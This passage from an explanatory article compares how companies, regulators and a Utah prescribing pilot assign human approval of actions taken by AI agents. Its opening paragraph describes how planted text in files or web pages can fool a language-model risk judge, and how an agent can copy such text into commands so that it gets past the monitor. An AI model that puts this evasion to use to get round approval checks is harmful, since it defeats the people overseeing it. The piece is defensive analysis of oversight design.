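AWS also wants fixed rules to determine how risky an action is. A language model may advise, but it shouldn't make the final decision if it reads the same untrusted material that the request draws on, because an attacker could plant text there that makes a dangerous action look harmless. Anthropic uses a language model to judge risk, but reduces the danger by not showing it the files and web pages that the agent has read. This protection is incomplete because the agent can still copy text from them into a command that the model sees.

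The tool a company picks determines whom the software asks for approval. In one AWS service, the agent pauses and the application asks its own user to confirm, which AWS considers suitable when the user is also the approver. In another, the whole workflow pauses while a separate reviewer decides. The renewal needs the second kind because the analyst makes the request and the director has to approve the discount.

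Even then, the AWS service reaches the director only through an approval application built by the customer. The application shows the director the request and passes the answer back, and the workflow resumes on whatever answer the application sends. That application is the natural place to check the discount against the approver's limit, but the advice doesn't include this check. It includes logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision and the times, but not the source of the reviewer's authority.

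AWS is more thorough about the power to stop. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or to management, or the system should fall back on a safe default, which normally means blocking the action. A second reviewer needs the same authority to decide as the first. Otherwise, an analyst who can't reach the director could let the request time out so that it goes to a colleague who lacks that authority.

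### Which work companies still give to a person

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how three of Anthropic's customers use automatic mode. Anthropic chose and published these stories to promote the product, so they're weak evidence of how well it works. They're more informative about where satisfied users still want to approve things themselves:

- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou uses automatic mode for all his coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches it off and checks each review before it goes out.
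- At Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, Chad Kunsman checks every step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.
- At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set automatic mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

All three take back control when an action affects more than their own work. One person's right to decide tends to end at roughly the same point, although none of them gives this as the reason. Magnussen doesn't like an agent speaking for him, and Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

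These are also individual choices, and a colleague in a hurry could choose differently. Before automatic mode existed, Zhou had started to build something closer to an assigned sign-off. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. Regardless of each engineer's settings, Gusto routes agents' calls to many outside tools through a central gateway. The gateway restricts what agents can do before automatic mode makes any judgement.

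GitHub does not count the requester's own approval of AI-written code, and this rule doesn't depend on individual choices either. But the second reviewer may still know too little about the code or lack the authority to decide that the change should go live.

### A medical pilot with named stages

Utah has approved a pilot that sets out the approver, the scope and the stages of review together. As Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions on October 5 without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human review loosens as the number of patients grows:

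| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician stop a prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | No, but can correct it |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | No, and sees only some of them |

A medical licence gives a physician the right to prescribe and is evidence of the competence to do so, but the renewal pilot separates the two. Physicians can stop a prescription only during the first stage. From the 101st patient on, prescriptions are authorised by the state's permission for the pilot, without a physician's prior approval.

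The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 100 and *p* = 3%, this is about 5%. If the physicians notice every error, 100 prescriptions without a serious one would therefore be reasonable evidence that the rate of serious errors is below 3%, and 500 would be similar evidence that it is below 0.6%. That may be enough for a short list of acne creams, but even 0.6% would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

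The software company could use the same stages for its discounts. The director might approve the first 100 offers between 10% and 20% before they go out, then review the next 400 afterward. But patients can stop using a cream, while an accepted offer may bind the company for three years, so the director would need to keep approving the largest deals before they go out.

### What each rule asks for

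| Rule or practice | Right to decide | Competence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Unclear, because "authority" is undefined | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes, from two people | Yes |
| AI Act, police searches of recorded material | Yes, a court or similar body | Not mentioned | Yes |
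| Singapore's framework (guidance) | Partly, through allocated responsibilities | Partly, through measures against automation bias | Yes, at checkpoints |
| NIST's project (comment stage) | Under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | No, only a user's presence | No | Yes, when it asks |
| Codex's automated reviewer | No, only a user's presence, unless company policy forbids the override | No | Yes, when it asks |
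| AWS's advice | Left to the customer | No, but reviewers must get enough context | Yes, and silence normally blocks |
| GitHub's review rule | Partly, by excluding the person who made the request | No | Yes |
| Utah's pilot | Yes, a physician at first and then the state's permission | Yes | Only for the first 100 patients |

The police rule and the Utah pilot each cover one kind of decision, and the law had already established who may make it. A company's agent handles many kinds of decision in one plan. No regulator will list them, so the company itself has to decide who may make each kind.
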